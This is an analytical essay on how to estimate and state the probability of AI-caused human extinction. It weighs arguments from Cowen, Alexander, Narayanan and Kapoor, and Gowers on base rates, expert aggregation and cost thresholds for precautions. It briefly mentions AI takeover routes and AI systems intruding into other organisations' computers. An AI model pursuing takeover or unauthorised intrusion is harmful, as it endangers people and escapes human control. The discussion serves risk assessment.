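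Past predictions of doom form a third class. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not happened. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues that these mistakes can't justify dismissing all such worries. As with past incidents, nobody would be here to count a prediction that came true. The record is a reason to give little weight to the mere fact that somebody is predicting doom. It is weaker evidence against a particular argument, because a preacher's date for Judgement Day and a calculation about igniting atmospheric nitrogen fail for different reasons.

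Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this exchange of rival base rates and agrees with those who say forecasters should avoid it altogether. That advice is too strict, because a forecaster can report the probability each of several reference classes implies and the weight each gets, which at least lets a critic see how the forecaster reached the final number.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

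*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay comparing the two camps, suggests that they disagree most deeply about how much anyone can know or predict about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first published in 2023, that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term results of a change as radical as AI, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would lead to. He thinks the right response to forecasts of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

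Cowen also distrusts the way people come to believe in the danger. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so a story about the end of the world is easier to tell than one in which a complicated world survives. The longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become and the more they think they can foresee it. He adds that the recent period of stability is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so the choice is between kinds of upheaval, and it makes sense to choose one with large benefits. He supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

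Alexander replied that Cowen had committed what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty would not reassure anyone.

Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument. The first is to start from the low base rate of things killing humanity, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The second is to count scenarios. If the aliens might be missionaries, scientists, traders or a hundred other things, and they kill us in only one of these scenarios, the chance might seem to be 1 percent. But anyone can lower that figure by adding harmless scenarios, and there is no reason to treat them all as equally likely. The third is to assign a probability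 of zero to anything that hasn't been proved. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander's summary is unfair to Cowen in one respect, because Cowen doesn't claim that everything will be fine. He expects a lot of bad disruption, and argues for going ahead because of the benefits and because he sees no stable alternative. But he does call existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and Alexander's objection to this succeeds, because many different futures could end in extinction. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and thirty of them ended in extinction, each one would be a distant possibility, but the chance of extinction would be 30 percent.

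Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He says a person asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up, should answer 50 percent. But the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the options are "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", but one third if they are "everyone dies", "some people die" and "nobody dies". If every number of survivors from zero to eight billion were equally likely, extinction would have almost no chance. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support Cowen's "distant" or anybody's 50 percent. Alexander accepts that any figure other than 50 percent needs a specific case behind it, and his own was 33 percent. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander's estimate has since ranged between one in five and one in three.

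More recently, Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to name investments that would follow from their forecasts. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly advised him to buy shares, including those of the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, which is good for the companies involved until it causes a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might therefore buy much the same investments as someone who puts it at 85 percent, so market prices are a poor test of which of them is right.

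### Does the argument prove too much?

Sceptics have a better reply than agnosticism, which is that every technology has routes to disaster that nobody has listed. If unlisted routes were enough to justify alarm, they would justify it about every technology, including railways, vaccines and the telephone.

In a comment on Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a reader objects that before worrying about AI, a person ought to have something that strongly distinguishes it from everything else they could worry about. The reader is right, so an allowance for unlisted routes has to come from facts about AI. Developers are deliberately making AI systems better at solving problems in ways the developers did not think of, and in 2026 several of these systems got into other organisations' computers. Neither is true of batteries. These facts justify a larger allowance for AI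 than for batteries, but they don't determine how large it should be.

A plan to take over the world could also fail because of unforeseen obstacles. A laboratory's equipment might not work as expected, soldiers or engineers might cut the power, or something might happen that neither the planner nor the analyst had considered. The same obstacle might affect many routes. Someone who adds an allowance for unlisted routes should therefore subtract one for unlisted obstacles.

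Allowances for unknown routes and unknown obstacles cancel out only in the middle of the probability range. If the listed routes add up to 0.1 percent, unknown obstacles can remove at most 0.1 percentage points, while unknown routes could add several. Near 100 percent, unknown obstacles could lower the estimate by more than unknown routes could raise it. Like doubt about an argument, ignorance is therefore a reason to question Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent as well as an estimate of one in a million.

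Calling a danger "not ruled out" doesn't give its probability, which could be one in 20, one in 1,000 or one in a million. People who feel they can't dismiss a danger often settle on about 1 or 5 percent, perhaps because smaller numbers feel like dismissal. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the idea that unprecedented events deserve a minimum of 1 percent. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay argues that large systems often push probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that past industrial and scientific revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

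The essay is right that no rule sets a floor of 1 percent. But the chance of 40 heads is one in a trillion only if the coins are fair and independent. If there is a one in a thousand chance that all the coins are two-headed, the chance of 40 heads is also about one in a thousand, and adding more coins hardly lowers it. Justifying a very small probability for AI would require similar assurance that the reasons for safety could not all fail together.

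### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting these risks is a reasonable academic exercise, but they object to governments using the results. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation that does not depend on beliefs reasonable people reject, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is not such an explanation.

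They also argue that no track record could show whose estimates to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The first is better, but it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing this in their scores under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

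This is a strong argument against treating a good record of predicting elections as proof of skill at predicting extinction. It applies equally to people who give very low estimates, because no record could show that their "one in a million" was more accurate than someone else's 1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for underestimating the probability of a rare event than for overestimating it. They say that someone who is unsure will therefore report a figure near the top of their range. They qualify this in a note, saying that the rules reward reporting the average of the range when the middle might better represent what the person believes. But the average is the right figure to report, because it accounts for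 the small chance that the risk is high.

They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. In the comments on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Englander added that policies meant to work across the range of estimates should also work if the risk is high.

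Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible", for example, is a forecast. Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which had no obvious reference class. While newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade, the site's combined forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This example supports using numbers, but it is a single case chosen by a Metaculus employee, and forecasters could check the outcome within weeks.

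Forecasting events that people can check may offer some middle ground. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses caused by AI, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The smaller losses may happen often enough to test the forecasters, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones. How much we can learn depends on whether big disasters come about in the same way as small ones.

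For policy, the exact probability of extinction is often less useful than knowing whether it is high enough to justify a particular precaution.

### Burden of proof as a question of costs

Each side tends to think the other has to prove its case. Cowen has argued that the people who worry about AI need a more convincing case, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, puts the burden on the other side, arguing that precautions and further research are urgent if there is even a 1 percent chance that within ten years people will build something humanity might not survive.

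A burden of proof sets how much evidence is required before acting on a claim, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require stronger evidence than civil courts because jailing an innocent person is worse than making the wrong person pay a debt. A jury can therefore properly acquit someone who is probably guilty. Similarly, a failure to prove that AI is dangerous might be a good reason not to ban it, but it doesn't mean the probability of disaster is low.

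The costs can be put into a formula. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cost L, and the precaution would remove a fraction r of the risk. The precaution is worth its cost when the probability of disaster is higher than:

p = C / (r × L)

For a precaution that costs $10 billion, the threshold falls as the possible loss grows:

| Possible loss | Threshold if the precaution removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes a tenth |
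|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A probability that would be acceptable for a cyberattack on a bank may be far too high for the loss of human control. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes the same point in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he notes that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

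Several apparent disputes about probability are about the other variables. One commenter on the philosopher's essay says that even with a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, safety research would not be worth funding, because nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. This amounts to claiming that r is close to zero. Cowen's point that AI could help with other existential risks amounts to claiming that C is large. If delaying AI caused a million deaths through slower medical progress, and the delay removed the whole danger to eight billion people, the threshold would be one in 8,000. If the delay removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be one in 800.

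The formula doesn't work if the loss is infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They are right to reject this reasoning as a guide for governments. If the loss is finite, a small enough probability is acceptable, and a sceptic can win the argument by showing that the risk is below the threshold. Astral Codex Ten mentions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept his "Faust parameter". Anyone who calls a risk "low enough" has such a limit, even if they haven't worked it out.

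### Your 0.1 percent and the experts' 5 percent

Someone who has thought carefully about AI might put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent when the median expert says 5 percent. Philosophers disagree about how far that person should move toward the expert figure. David Christensen imagines two friends at a restaurant who each work out their share of the bill in their heads. They are equally good at this, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Thomas Kelly replies that it matters who did the sum correctly, and that a person who has judged the evidence well need not give up their conclusion because an equally able person has judged it badly. Kelly's advice is hard to apply because both friends think they did the sum correctly.

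Standing firm is sometimes clearly right. If your friend says that your share of the bill is $450 and the whole bill is less than that, you can be sure the mistake is theirs, because a share can't be larger than the bill. Nobody has an equally simple check that rules out a 5 percent probability of AI doom, though some sceptics see such predictions the same way. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the scenarios preposterous.

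If you do decide to give the experts equal weight, you still have to choose how to combine the numbers. The obvious way is to take the average:

(0.1% + 5%) / 2 = 2.55%

The other common way uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Your odds are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.0010, and the experts' are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526. The geometric mean is the square root of the two multiplied together:

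√(0.0010 × 0.0526) ≈ 0.0073, which is a probability of about 0.7%

So two reasonable methods give answers that differ by a factor of three and a half, one above 1 percent and one below it. They differ even more when one estimate is extreme:

| Your estimate | Experts' estimate | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.55% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
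| 0 | 5% | 2.5% | 0 |

The simple average makes sense if you think that either you or the experts are right and you can't tell which. It has the same structure as the formula for argument failure, with the experts' figure as the risk if your argument is wrong. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity, each probably off by some factor. Bates considers it a sound default for estimates of AI risk but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the simple average. The last row shows a weakness of the geometric mean, which is that a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, however many experts give higher figures.

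You can also give the experts less than half the weight. Using the average, you can stay below 1 percent if you give them no more than about 18 percent of the weight. This is useful because it turns "I think they are wrong" into a claim that you are at least 82 percent sure your view is better.

An estimate should also count each argument only once. Zoellner starts from 13 percent, the figure on the prediction market Manifold, and then doubles the odds to allow for the general argument that powerful AI might be dangerous. (This gives 23 percent, although the post says 30.) Doubling the odds is valid only if the bettors had never heard that argument, an assumption Zoellner makes to be generous. If they had heard it, the 13 percent already took it into account.

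### When to discount the experts, and when to discount yourself

Expertise deserves the most weight where experts get regular feedback. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* observes that a doctor's reading of a scan is worth far more than a child's, but that the doctor's opinion about a coming apocalypse may be worth no more than the child's. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that when a senior researcher at Anthropic says "10 percent", the public hears an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. This is a good reason to give the experts' number less weight, but a weaker reason to ignore what they know about the parts of the question they study, such as how quickly AI is improving and how reliably anyone can control it.

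Another reason to discount experts is that their opinions may not be independent. A hundred researchers who have all read the same few books provide closer to a handful of independent opinions than a hundred. Commercial interest is a less convincing reason. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

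People who haven't heard the replies to their own objections have reason to give their own judgment less weight. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, starting with the arguments that first occur to people, then the usual answers, then the replies to those answers, and so on. He says his own arguments against the danger belonged to the first layer until recently. He had also noticed that very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about the subject much less than about climate change. He took this as a reason to read more, not to adopt their estimate, and he remains very uncertain.

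A record of wrong predictions is another reason for caution. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander lists occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, including a 2022 guess that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, which they soon got right. This record should make Pinker less sure about the limits of future systems, but it is less directly relevant to his doubts about whether such systems would want to harm anyone. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

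One commenter on the philosopher's essay says that people should weigh arguments and ignore who makes them. Another replies that people know their own judgement of an argument can be wrong, so they should assign some probability to having misjudged it. That seems right, and it applies to the experts too, who have to explain why capable people, including many superforecasters, give estimates of 0.1 percent.

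### How to state the probability

Someone who wants others to take a low estimate seriously can present it in six steps. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. Name the outcome, and say what precautions you expect people to take. For example: AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with companies and governments responding about as well as they do now.
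2. Give a time span, such as the next 100 years.
3. List the routes you have considered and give their combined probability. Say this is 0.07 percent.
4. Add an allowance for unlisted routes, after subtracting something for unlisted obstacles, and explain its size. If it is 0.03 percentage points, the total is 0.1 percent.
5. Estimate the chance that your reasoning is wrong and the risk if it is. With a 10 percent chance of error, and the experts' 5 percent as the risk in that case, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59 percent.
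6. Compare the result with what experts said when asked about the same outcome and time span, and give your reason for the difference. Their median for this question was 5 percent, more than eight times higher. Since step 5 has already used their figure, do not average with it again.

In this example, the estimate for the listed routes contributes 0.09 percentage points to the total, and the chance that the reasoning is wrong contributes 0.5. Independent evidence that the reasoning is sound would therefore do more to support a figure well below 0.59 percent than examining the listed routes again.
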